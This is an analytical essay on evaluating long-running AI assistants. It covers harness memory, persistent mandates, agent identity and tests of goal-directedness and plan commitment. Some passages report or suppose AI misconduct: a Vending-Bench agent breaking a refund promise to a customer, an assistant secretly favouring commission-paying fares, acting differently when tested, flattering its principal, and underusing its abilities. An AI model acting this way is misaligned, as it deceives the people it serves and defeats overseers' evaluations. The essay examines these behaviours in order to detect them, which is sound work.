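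When the model restarts on Friday, Cloudflare warns, the original prompt and the earlier chain of thought are gone. Cloudflare gives three ways to rebuild the context. The harness can replay the whole conversation, which is simple but expensive, and a three-month conversation won't fit into the model's input. It can store a short note before the agent sleeps, recording what the agent was waiting for and what to do with each possible result. Or it can store a plan with the current step marked, which Cloudflare considers the most robust option. Anthropic's Managed Agents product keeps a full log of each session outside the model's input, so the model can reread the parts it needs. The log protects against a bad summary, provided something prompts the model to check it.

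Permissions matter more at night, when nobody is there to ask. An assistant that needs approval has to save its request, pause, and resume when the answer arrives. Its work and its questions reach the principal through the outbox. AWS's *Introducing Pizza Bot, an open source inbox for AI agents* explains that without an outbox, people watch a chat window scroll while an agent works, only to find that it stopped halfway for an approval.

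Most of this machinery is ordinary software engineering, and none of it is intelligent. Anthropic attributes the recent return of always-on agents to the models' better judgement and lower prices. On one long coding benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5.

### Two products

Pizza Bot and OpenAI's Dots both work in the background, but they persist in different ways. A person gives Pizza Bot, an open-source agent, a task, and it reports back when it has finished or is stuck. The program may run for a long time, but a person gives it authority to act by assigning the task.

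Dots are personal assistants that OpenAI launched in September 2026 and offered to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese launch page, says each dot has its own cloud computer, can work towards its user's goals around the clock, connects to more than 4,000 apps and learns from feedback. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says dots "can take on ongoing responsibilities". In one example, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

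A person could do that job in perhaps a quarter of an hour, so it requires only a short time horizon. But the dot needs a record of the purchase, a trigger to check prices weeks later, and a mandate that continues after the television arrives. The mandate also has limits. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that a dot's unprompted background research uses read-only tools, that users can write rules to block actions or require approval for them, and that sensitive jobs such as changing a password are left to the user.

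### Symbiotic agency

Ferreira calls the kind of relationship that OpenAI is advertising "symbiotic agency". This is delegated agency in which the mandate persists over time, and the assistant stays coupled to the principal's situation and personalises its help within authorised bounds. As part of the coupling, the assistant estimates the principal's condition, such as whether they are too busy to interrupt, and should be suitably uncertain about its estimate. A coding agent that completes one job for a developer is delegated but not symbiotic.

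The standing mandate partly serves to limit the other conditions. As Ferreira says, an assistant that monitors someone's messages and health all day and learns their habits without revocable authorisation is surveillance.

Coupling is the hardest condition to test. An assistant perceives nothing while it is inactive, but it would be strange if a two-minute pause ended the coupling. It seems better to treat coupling as a delay, measured from a change in the principal's life to the resulting change in what the assistant does. If the principal breaks a leg on Tuesday and the assistant is still booking walking tours on Friday, it wasn't coupled in any useful sense, however often it ran in between. A dot as OpenAI describes it would probably meet all the conditions, but a product page can't show how good the dot's estimates of its user are.

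### One agent or many runs?

On Monday, one run of an AI system might put a fare to Lisbon on hold, and on Friday another run might read a note about the hold and buy the ticket. Whether one agent did both depends on what makes something the same agent over time, a question philosophers have long debated about people.

Cloudflare treats the agent as one agent across its runs. It calls agents "durable identities, not always-on processes", and the agent's name routes every event to the same stored state. People, too, are considered the same person after they sleep. John Locke argued in the 1690s that being the same person consists in being conscious of one's past actions, and Friday's run has access to Monday's through notes. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that if an imagined man who has lost his memory consults a notebook as readily as other people consult their memories, the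 notebook is part of his mind. Their argument could also answer the objection that an agent reading a note is not really remembering.

However, Friday's run has Monday's conclusion without the thinking that produced it, like a locum doctor reading a chart. A developer can also start two runs from copies of the same notes, and each has an equal claim to be Monday's agent, though they are plainly distinct from each other. The vendor can replace the model between runs, which is a bigger change than a person undergoes in a night's sleep. Memory also fades, which Thomas Reid used as an objection to Locke in 1785. In his example, an old general remembers being a brave young officer, and the officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten the flogging. On Locke's view, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy. An assistant whose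 notes are summarised every month will reach the same position within months.

Locke's defenders usually reply that a chain of overlapping memories is enough for identity. That works for the assistant as well, but it makes the test for identity easy to pass, since the chain can stay unbroken even when the assistant has lost almost all the useful information it once had.

For most practical purposes, an evaluator doesn't need to settle whether an assistant remains the same agent from one run to the next. A hospital ward gives continuous care even though its nurses go home after every shift, as long as each shift passes on the patient's drug allergy, the doctor's orders and the promise to phone the family. An evaluator can test an assistant for the same kind of continuity by giving it a limit, a promise to keep and an unfinished job in one run, then checking on all three forty runs later and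 again after the vendor has changed the model.

How we count agents affects how we judge their conduct. If every run is a separate agent, each one can behave impeccably while together they serve the principal badly.

### The declined meetings

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine a "Secretary Agent" that handles correspondence for a woman who leads a research group. It drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines low-priority requests, dealing with dozens of items an hour. Suppose she hopes to start a joint project with a neighbouring laboratory, and people there send her twelve invitations to informal chats over one term. Each arrives in a busy week without an agenda, and the agent politely declines it. By the end of term, the laboratory has found another partner.

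This can happen without a single bad decision, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each refusal saves an hour, worth 1 point, and the joint project is worth 20 points but needs at least three meetings to start.

- Decline all twelve: 12 + 0 = 12
- Accept three and decline nine: 9 + 20 = 29

Over the term, the agency loss (the shortfall from the best authorised behaviour) is 17. Accepting any one invitation and refusing the other eleven would have given 11 + 0 = 11, which is worse than the 12 from refusing them all. Judged singly, each refusal was therefore the best choice available and has a loss of zero, so the separate losses add up to zero rather than 17.

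This example depends on the threshold of three meetings. If each meeting instead brought the project a little closer and was worth 20/12, or about 1.7 points, each refusal would have been a mistake on its own, and someone reading the emails one by one could have caught it. But many things people want from their working lives do have thresholds. A single coffee, for example, rarely determines whether two people collaborate.

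The few thousand tasks in the diary were not independent, but twelve separate runs treated them as if they were. The architecture encourages this because each event arrives on its own and a run deals with it. Archiving old tasks can make the problem worse. Cloudflare's example code moves tasks finished more than 30 days ago out of the agent's working state and into an archive, which is a sensible way to keep the state small. An assistant that archived its refusals this way would see perhaps only the last four.

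Baum and colleagues explain why the usual forms of supervision don't help much. If the principal approves every reply, she might as well write them herself. If she reviews the overall pattern every few months, she discovers a problem only after the laboratory has gone elsewhere.

### Writing down the longer-term reasons

Their diagnosis uses a distinction between proximal and distal reasons. A proximal reason is narrow and close to the action, such as a full week when declining an invitation. A distal reason is broader and further from the action, such as a commitment to good relations with collaborators. Baum and colleagues borrow the example of a self-driving car that brakes and merges perfectly but ignores its driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly.

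A system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. This is unusually close to an operational definition. An evaluator can give the assistant the same twelve invitations twice, once for a principal who wants the joint project and once for one who doesn't. If the replies are the same, the assistant isn't tracking that reason, however well it explains its replies.

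The proposed remedy is a "normative agenda", a written set of rules, constraints, values and conditions for escalation that the principal specifies before the assistant starts work. The assistant plans and acts within it. Afterwards the principal reads the logs and the assistant's justifications and revises the agenda for the next round. The research lead might write that she wants a project with the neighbouring laboratory, that at least three meetings a term should go ahead, and that the assistant should alert her if none has taken place by week five. The assistant can then act on this distal reason in the run that handles invitation number six.

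Human secretaries seldom need this in writing. According to Baum and colleagues, they learn their manager's broader reasons from training, the workplace and conversation, none of which is reliably available to an AI agent. That may be too pessimistic about an assistant with a good memory and a talkative principal, and OpenAI says that a dot learns how its user thinks. But learning from feedback could easily reinforce the error, because the assistant can't distinguish a principal who never sees the refusals from one who is happy with them, since neither complains. A written agenda at least lets her read the assistant's account of what she wants.

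Its obvious weakness is that she has to know what she wants and remember to write it down. Revising the agenda deals with this from the second term onwards, but the first laboratory is still lost. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and the declined meetings could be any of these. She may never have mentioned the project, the system may have turned what she said into a useless rule, the model may have failed to follow a good rule, or she may not have read the logs. They hold the principal answerable in every case, even when she is not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. That seems fair if she forgot to mention the project, but harsh if the model failed to follow a clear instruction.

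### Tests of long-run coherence

A test of long operation needs to score the whole run, not just the individual steps. A simulated business can be scored on its final bank balance, as in Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, haggles by email, sets prices, and handles late deliveries and refund requests. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Much stronger models have come out since.

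The final balance reveals the sort of failure that the declined meetings illustrate. An agent that puts off restocking every day, always for a decent reason, ends the year with little money. But the balance can't distinguish an agent that loses track of its goal from one that negotiates badly, since both lose money. It can also reward conduct that no owner would want. Andon Labs had told the agent to do whatever it took to maximise the balance, and found that Opus 4.6 had promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay, which was perfectly coherent with that instruction.

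The simulated owner also wants the same thing all year, which makes the job easier than a real assistant's, because real people change jobs, fall out with each other and stop liking places they used to like. A more realistic test would change one of the owner's longer-term reasons halfway through the year, tell the agent once, and count how many of its later decisions differed.

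## Goal-directedness and how it is tested

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's tendency to bring about a given outcome explains or predicts its behaviour. One test is to change the owner's wishes partway through a run. If an assistant's goal is to get its owner to a conference in Lisbon cheaply, we can predict that it will try another airport when fares rise and stop looking if the conference is cancelled.

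Evaluators have to infer an assistant's goals because the instructions in the harness only record what somebody asked for. The assistant may be pursuing something else, such as finishing quickly, and its behavior can look the same under either goal for a long time.

### Capability, autonomy and power

A weak chess player can try as hard to win as a grandmaster, and an assistant that could easily compare forty hotels may stop after three. If the assistant picks a bad hotel, the principal can't tell from the hotel whether the assistant was unable to find a better one or didn't use the ability it had.

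Goal-directedness also differs from autonomy. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. A system has autonomy in means if it works out how to reach a goal set by someone else, and autonomy in ends if it generates its own goals. An assistant needs autonomy in means, but its goals are supposed to come from its mandate. It can therefore be strongly goal-directed without having chosen any of its goals.

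Power to affect outcomes is different again. One measure of it is empowerment, the channel capacity between a system's actions and its later observations:

Empowerment = max over p(*a*) of I(*A*; *O*)

Here I(*A*; *O*) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the later observation *O* provides about which action *A* the system took. The maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing among the actions, p(*a*). A system with four buttons that each turn on a different light has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, but if all four turn on the same light, its empowerment is zero.

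Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, calculate empowerment for a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze. One arm contains cheese and the other an electric shock, placed at random, and a cue at the foot of the T shows which is which. The agent cannot leave an arm once it enters. Before it has seen the cue, going left and going right both offer an even chance of cheese or shock. It therefore has only two distinguishable actions, entering an arm or visiting the cue, and its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Once it has seen the cue, its three actions lead to three different observations, so its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Inside an arm, its actions make no difference, so its empowerment is zero.

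Wilson and colleagues propose empowerment as a metric of agency, but their maze shows why it can't measure goal-directedness. An agent that wants the cheese visits the cue and then walks into the arm with the cheese, so it loses all its empowerment by reaching its goal. The figures above also assume that the agent is free to choose any action. Wilson and colleagues note that if the calculation includes only the actions its preferences leave open, the agent has zero empowerment throughout, because it would only ever do one thing.

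The result also depends on what counts as an observation. A standard software version of the maze records the agent's position separately, so every action leads to a different observation and empowerment is at its maximum from the start. Giving an assistant a bank card increases its empowerment without changing what it is trying to do.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose work inspired two of the main tests of goal-directedness, described three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its physical state. From the design stance, we assume it will do what it was built to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as having beliefs and goals, and predict that it will do what would achieve those goals if those beliefs were true. Someone playing against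 a chess program can't follow its calculations, but can predict that it will take an undefended queen.

On Dennett's view, a system has goals if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour well enough. This view is attractive for language models because nobody can predict what they will do by reading their weights. Philosophers disagree about whether successful prediction is enough or whether real goals also require mental states. A test does not have to settle that disagreement, but it has to specify how accurate the predictions must be, in which situations, and compared with what.

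### The causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour "if their actions influenced the world in a different way". A firm that sets its price to make a profit fits this definition, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

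Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slides to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time.

- Choose right: (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70 chance of cheese
- Choose left: (0.75 × 0.1) + (0.25 × 0.9) = 0.30 chance of cheese

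On the original ice, a mouse that wants the cheese and a mouse that just likes running right both choose right, so an observer can't tell them apart. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four, the cheese is still usually on the right, but choosing left now gives the 0.70 chance of reaching it. After enough trials to learn about the change, the mouse that wants the cheese will switch to left, while the one that likes running right will keep choosing right.

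The same method can distinguish a system's end goals from the things it pursues only as a means. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position and the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. An evaluator could similarly test whether a booking assistant's goal is a reservation or just a confirmation message. The evaluator could set up a website that sends confirmations without making reservations, let the assistant find this out, and see whether it tries another site.

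A thermostat fails the causal test because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if heaters cooled rooms, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They reach a similar conclusion about most systems that learn by trial and error. The training process adapts when the effects of actions change, but the finished system no longer learns and generally doesn't adapt.

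A language model's weights are frozen while an assistant is in use, but the assistant can still adapt to what it reads. If an error message shows that an airline's "hold" button now charges the card, a capable assistant will stop pressing it. Miehling and colleagues call this contextual adaptation. Their definition of "functional agency" builds on the causal test and requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. Systems meet these requirements to different degrees, from thermostats, which have no outcome model and don't adapt, to humans, who can abandon a whole strategy. An evaluator who applies the causal test to an assistant should record what the assistant had a chance to learn, because no system can respond to a change it has no evidence of.

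The test has two main weaknesses. It gives only a yes-or-no answer, and it requires the evaluator to mark in advance which parts of the situation are adjustable "mechanisms", such as the slipperiness of the ice. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds no agent if the same situation is described without these labels. MacDermott and Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, later helped develop a measure that avoids both problems.

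### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than chance does. The evaluator first writes the goal as a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a number. The next step is to work out how a system pursuing that goal would behave at every level of competence. For each level, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing else about the system. This is the "maximum entropy" in the measure's name. For a single decision, it gives option *d* the probability

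P(*d*) = e^(β*U*(*d*)) / Σ e^(β*U*(*k*))

where the sum runs over all the options *k*, and β represents how reliably the system pursues the goal. The evaluator picks the β that best predicts the actual choices and compares the prediction with chance:

MEG = max over β of E[log₂ P(*d*) − log₂(1/*n*)]

E is the average over the system's actual choices, and *n* is the number of options. When there are several decisions, the evaluator adds up their terms.

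Suppose an assistant repeatedly chooses between a refundable and a non-refundable fare for a principal who always wants the refundable one, and it picks the refundable fare 80% of the time. The best-fitting β also gives the refundable fare a probability of 0.8.

- Prediction from the goal: (0.8 × log₂ 0.8) + (0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = −0.72
- Prediction from chance: log₂ 0.5 = −1
- MEG = −0.72 − (−1) = 0.28 bits

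MacDermott and colleagues give 0.19 for the same case because they use natural logarithms.

| Share of choices that serve the goal | MEG |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 20% | 0.28 bits |

An assistant that gets four out of five choices right scores little more than a quarter of the maximum. The score is easier to understand as an amount of evidence. Ten choices at that accuracy provide about 2.8 bits on average, or odds of roughly 7 to 1 in favour of the goal over random choice.

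In the last row of the table, an assistant that picks the refundable fare only 20% of the time gets the same score as one that picks it 80% of the time, because avoiding an outcome is as predictable as seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark results worse than chance, and anyone testing an assistant would surely want to add it.

The evaluator also has to vary the situation. If the refundable fare is always at the top of the list, an assistant that simply takes the top fare will score a full bit. If the evaluator shuffles the list, the same assistant will pick the refundable fare half the time and score zero.

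In a small simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues had an agent walk to a goal square while avoiding a cliff. Their goal-directedness score fell towards zero as they made more of the agent's moves random. It also fell, from 37.8 to 21.4 in natural-logarithm units, when they enlarged the goal from one square to two, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The agent behaved optimally in both cases. When an algorithm instead searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score hardly fell, from 34.3 to 32.1, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal square and so appeared to be aiming for that one in particular. Similarly, an assistant that may book any hotel under €250 but always books the same one will appear to be aiming for that hotel.

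Calculating this score requires running alternative behaviours in the same environment, so an assistant's logs alone are not enough. In practice this means using a simulation, and the calculation may be infeasible for large ones. The score also applies only to the situations tested. Two almost identical systems can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different parts of the environment.

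### The capability-adjusted test

A low MEG score may mean that a system lacks ability rather than that it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by defining goal-directedness as a "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They compare what a model achieves with what it would have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

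GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Each result is an average over many attempts. A score of 1 means that the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than random behaviour. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

The tasks involve simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It may measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements have a random error of around 10%, so it needs to average several. Everitt and colleagues first tested the model's measuring ability by asking it only to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured every block as carefully as it did in that test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that random towers average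 15 cm, the simulated towers average 17 cm, and the model's actual towers average 16 cm. Its score would be (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

Other tasks required the model to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and sometimes to build the towers despite interruptions. In the building task, the simulation replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and inserted irrelevant Wikipedia passages into 20% of its updates.

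Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most didn't fully use their abilities, and every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on. GPT-4o could build a specified tower almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when it also had to work out which tower to build. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not enough for it to fully use its abilities.

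The companies have since released much stronger models, so these scores are a poor guide to current assistants. The method is still useful because a principal could easily miss this kind of failure. An evaluator could count how many hotel reviews an assistant reads when checking them is its only task, then count again when the hotel is one item in a week-long itinerary.

The method depends on the model doing its best in the short subtasks. If it makes less than a full effort there too, the evaluator will underestimate its ability and the score will be too high. The model must also understand how the subtasks fit together, or poor planning will look like a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although they needed prompting to consider more than their first idea. The models also ranked in roughly the same order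 across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task.

### Looking for the goal inside the model

A system can also fail because it is mistaken about the world. An assistant that books a hotel on the wrong side of Lisbon may give too little weight to distance, or it may have the wrong address for the conference. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests with analysis of the model's internal activity to try to distinguish these causes.

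In one test, GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model with public weights, had to move to a goal square on a grid. The model could see the whole grid, which ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floor to a dense maze. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Every move was optimal on open floor, but only 66.6% were in the densest mazes.

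Arghal and colleagues then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, without making the grids harder. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect, as one would expect if the model was pursuing the goal rather than, say, favouring one direction. The model also succeeded every time it had to fetch a key and open a door on the way.

A key with no door affected the model's behaviour more. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its few wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The goal in the prompt therefore wasn't the only influence on its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress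 in games.

The internal analysis used probes, which are small programs trained to identify what was in each square of the grid from the numbers the model computed as it ran. The better type of probe got about 70% of the squares right and usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions, but it was much worse at locating walls. The result was an imprecise map that may represent what the model "believed" about the grid.

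On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on this decoded map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid. With behavioural testing alone, these 57.9% would have counted as failures to pursue the goal, but they may have been sensible moves by a model with an inaccurate map.

The 57.9% figure probably overstates how many errors the map explains. Two of the four moves are often optimal on an open grid, so even an arbitrary wrong map would match some of the mistakes. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall than the decoded map did. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred map to one exact goal position, and the match improved when they allowed several likely positions.

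It is also unclear whether the model used the information that the probes found. To test this, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. This had no effect on the model's moves when they changed a single layer, and altered its behaviour only when they changed every layer at once. They leave the causal link between the information and the model's behaviour as an open problem.

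### The objection that any behaviour fits some goal

A critic can invent a goal to fit any behaviour, so finding one may seem to prove nothing. For example, an assistant that misses every deadline could be described as succeeding at the goal of missing deadlines. Dennett gave the example of a lectern, which we could describe as wanting to stay at the centre of the civilised world. The description fits, but it predicts nothing that we didn't already know from the fact that lecterns stay where people put them.

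MacDermott and colleagues accept that a system with fixed behaviour always gets the maximum score if the goal can refer to the system's own actions. They avoid the problem by defining goals over outcomes, such as where the mouse ends up, and mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative. They therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. An evaluator testing an assistant should look at outcomes such as reservations, bank balances and meetings.

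Changing the situation also reveals goals that were invented to fit past behavior. An assistant's bookings over six months might fit both the goal of finding cheap flights and a goal that just lists the flights it booked. If the principal then moves to Porto, only the first goal predicts what the assistant will book next.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a harder version of the objection, which applies even to sensible goals. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Adding a condition to a goal always produces another goal, and there is no general way to tell which one a system has. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score describes only how well a system fits the observer's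 chosen model.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a goal-directedness score depends on the observer's choices, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. Two evaluators who agree on the candidate goals, the outcomes and the situations should get the same score, and anyone can check whether the favoured goal predicts an assistant's next hundred bookings. Evaluators can also distinguish two versions of a goal by finding a case where the versions conflict. If an assistant might be looking for cheap flights or for cheap flights that land before nine, seeing whether it books a very cheap flight that lands at midnight will help show which. No evaluator can test every possible condition, but a principal cares about only some of them. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such scores as practical tools if researchers make their assumptions clear.

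The argument about interaction is more of a problem for assistants. When two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. An assistant faces the same problem when it haggles with a hotel's booking agent, or when its principal changes their habits in response to it.

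Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that probes can find goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a probe given only a network's weights identified the network's task no better than chance. Many different sets of weights can do the same job. Arghal and colleagues had an easier problem, because they read a single model's activity while it worked and decoded the location of a goal that the prompt had already specified. Reading an unknown goal from inside an assistant would be much harder than either experiment.

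### Whether the goal is the principal's

Everitt and colleagues measure only effort towards the goal in the prompt. An assistant's prompt might include requests from the principal, rules from the vendor and a fraudulent email that the model has mistaken for an instruction. An assistant that used all its abilities to pay the fraudster would score 1 for that goal. A low score for the principal's goal can also indicate some other goal. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may have trained a model to give short answers and finish promptly, which would discourage it from measuring a block ten times.

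An assistant pursuing a different goal can also score above zero for the principal's goal if the two goals usually lead to the same choice. Suppose an assistant chooses between two fares and always picks the one that pays its vendor a commission, which is also the better fare for the principal in 80% of cases. Its MEG score is 0.28 bits for the principal's goal and 1 bit for the commission. An evaluator who calculated only the score for the principal's goal might conclude that the assistant was trying to help but was unreliable. If the test had included only cases where the commission fare was also the better one, both scores would have been 1 bit. To distinguish the two goals, the evaluator has to consider the commission as a possible goal and include cases where the commission fare is worse for the principal. Even that might not be enough if the assistant can recognise a test and behave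 differently during it.

Comparing principals with different wishes, as in the test with the twelve invitations, would catch the assistant that follows the commission, but not one that seeks approval. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest identifying a system's goal by what it adapts to, and give the example of a language model that adjusts its answers to the user's political leanings. The model's goal might be to please the user or to get more reward. To tell whether an assistant is serving its principal or only pleasing them, an evaluator needs cases where the right action is unwelcome, such as admitting a booking error that the principal would probably never have noticed.

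An assistant might also influence what its principal wants. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposed content recommender that tries to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of its users. This design is meant to remove any incentive to manipulate users' opinions. But if the developers build the user model from past behaviour, the recommender's choices will still depend on how its recommendations change people's views. By the causal test, it may be influencing its users in a goal-directed way, although nobody gave it that goal. An assistant that learns from its principal's reactions could develop the same tendency, and would seem increasingly helpful as the principal's wishes became easier to satisfy.

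Even when the goal is the principal's own, the highest possible goal-directedness score may be undesirable. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles call for only partial goal-directedness. For example, making money is good, but not by fraud. Similarly, a principal who asks for the cheapest fare to Lisbon doesn't want the assistant to claim a student discount the principal doesn't qualify for. An assistant that pays the full fare will score lower on minimizing the price but serve its principal better.

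## Planning and commitment to plans

Planning means forming a sequence of steps towards a goal, keeping to it, and revising it when there is reason to. Two assistants might try equally hard to get their principal to a conference in Lisbon. One works out afresh every morning which flight looks best. The other settles on a Wednesday evening flight, reserves a hotel from that night, and asks a colleague to chair the weekly meeting. Only the second is planning. Tests of AI agents mostly measure whether they can form a plan. It is harder to observe whether they keep to one, or whether they revise it for good reasons.

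### Bratman's theory of intention

Much of the philosophy of planning comes from Michael Bratman. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he asks why people form intentions for the future instead of deciding what to do when the time comes. One answer is that deliberation takes time, so people who left every decision to the last moment would make many of them badly. The other is that people need to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves.

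An intention settles what a person will do, so they can stop weighing that question and start working out how to do it. It also rules out conflicting options. In Bratman's example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he needs to get from his hotel to the airport. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he also plans to see an old friend that afternoon, so the limousine is ruled out. He then only has to compare the speed and cost of a cab and a bus.

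Three norms keep this system working. Consistency requires a person's plans to be compatible with each other and with the person's beliefs. Means-end coherence requires people to work out the steps of a plan in time to carry them out, though not all at once. Someone flying on Sunday evening needn't decide on Thursday whether to take a cab or a bus to the airport. Stability requires people, by default, not to reopen questions they have settled.

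Unlike intentions, desires can conflict without the person being irrational. A principal may want to attend both a conference in Lisbon and a wedding on the same day, but can't rationally intend to do both. Even the stronger of the two desires isn't an intention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes as "not merely predominant desire".

An intention also differs from a prediction. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a legal paper that draws on Bratman, stresses that plans are commitments that shape later reasoning. If heavy traffic makes it likely that a traveller will miss a flight, someone who is only predicting the traveller's movements should change the prediction, but the traveller, who intends to catch the flight, should leave earlier. This distinction matters for language models, because "next I will book the hotel" could be a commitment or just a likely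 continuation of the text.

Stability is the most complicated of the norms, because intentions sometimes have to change. Bratman holds that people must reconsider an intention if they come to believe they can't carry it out. Other news, such as learning at the theatre door that the tickets cost more than expected, only gives them some reason to reconsider. Reconsidering also has drawbacks, because other plans may depend on the first one. Suppose a fare €20 cheaper appears for a flight three hours later, after the assistant has arranged a dinner in Lisbon around the earlier arrival. An assistant with no existing plans might choose the later flight, but it can still be reasonable for this one to keep the earlier flight.

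A program that can compare a hundred itineraries in a few seconds may have less need to commit to a plan. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* quotes an early concession by AI researchers that a separate filter on options may be redundant if deliberation is extremely simple. But easy deliberation removes only one of Bratman's two reasons for planning, which is that agents have limited time to deliberate. The other reason, coordination, still applies. The colleague has agreed to chair the meeting and somebody in Lisbon has booked a table, and they would soon tire of an assistant that changed the arrangements every morning.

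Some philosophers deny that intentions are a separate kind of mental state. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, argues that intentions are pairs of desires and beliefs. Cariani thinks the dispute matters little for building artificial agents, and that seems right. A designer can give intentions a special role in a program whatever they consist of, and an evaluator can test whether they play that role.

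### Turning intentions into program conditions

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) proposed a design for a program with limited capacity to reason. The program stores beliefs, desires, intentions organised into plans, and a library of plans it knows how to carry out. A filter discards options that conflict with the program's current plans, which limits how much reasoning it has to do. A second mechanism, the filter override, lets some conflicting options through for consideration, though the program may well keep its old plan after considering them.

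The override has to take much less effort than full deliberation to be worth having. Cariani proposes reconsidering when a conflicting option is valuable enough on a single dimension that takes almost no effort to check. For flights, that dimension could be price. An assistant might look into airports and arrival times only when a new fare saves at least €100.

This design helped to start a tradition of belief-desire-intention systems. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe the three states as the system's information, its motivation and its deliberation. The tradition needed a precise account of commitment, and Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), supplied one by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. Their basic concept is the persistent goal. An agent has *p* as a persistent goal if it meets two conditions:

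1. It wants *p* to become true and believes that *p* is not true now.
2. It will not drop the goal until it believes either that *p* has come true or that *p* never will.

Roughly, an agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done it knowingly. Cohen and Levesque also wanted their theory to allow for side effects that an agent expects but doesn't intend. Suppose the Wednesday flight means the principal will miss choir practice. If the choir moves practice to Tuesday, the assistant doesn't have to find another way to make the principal miss it.

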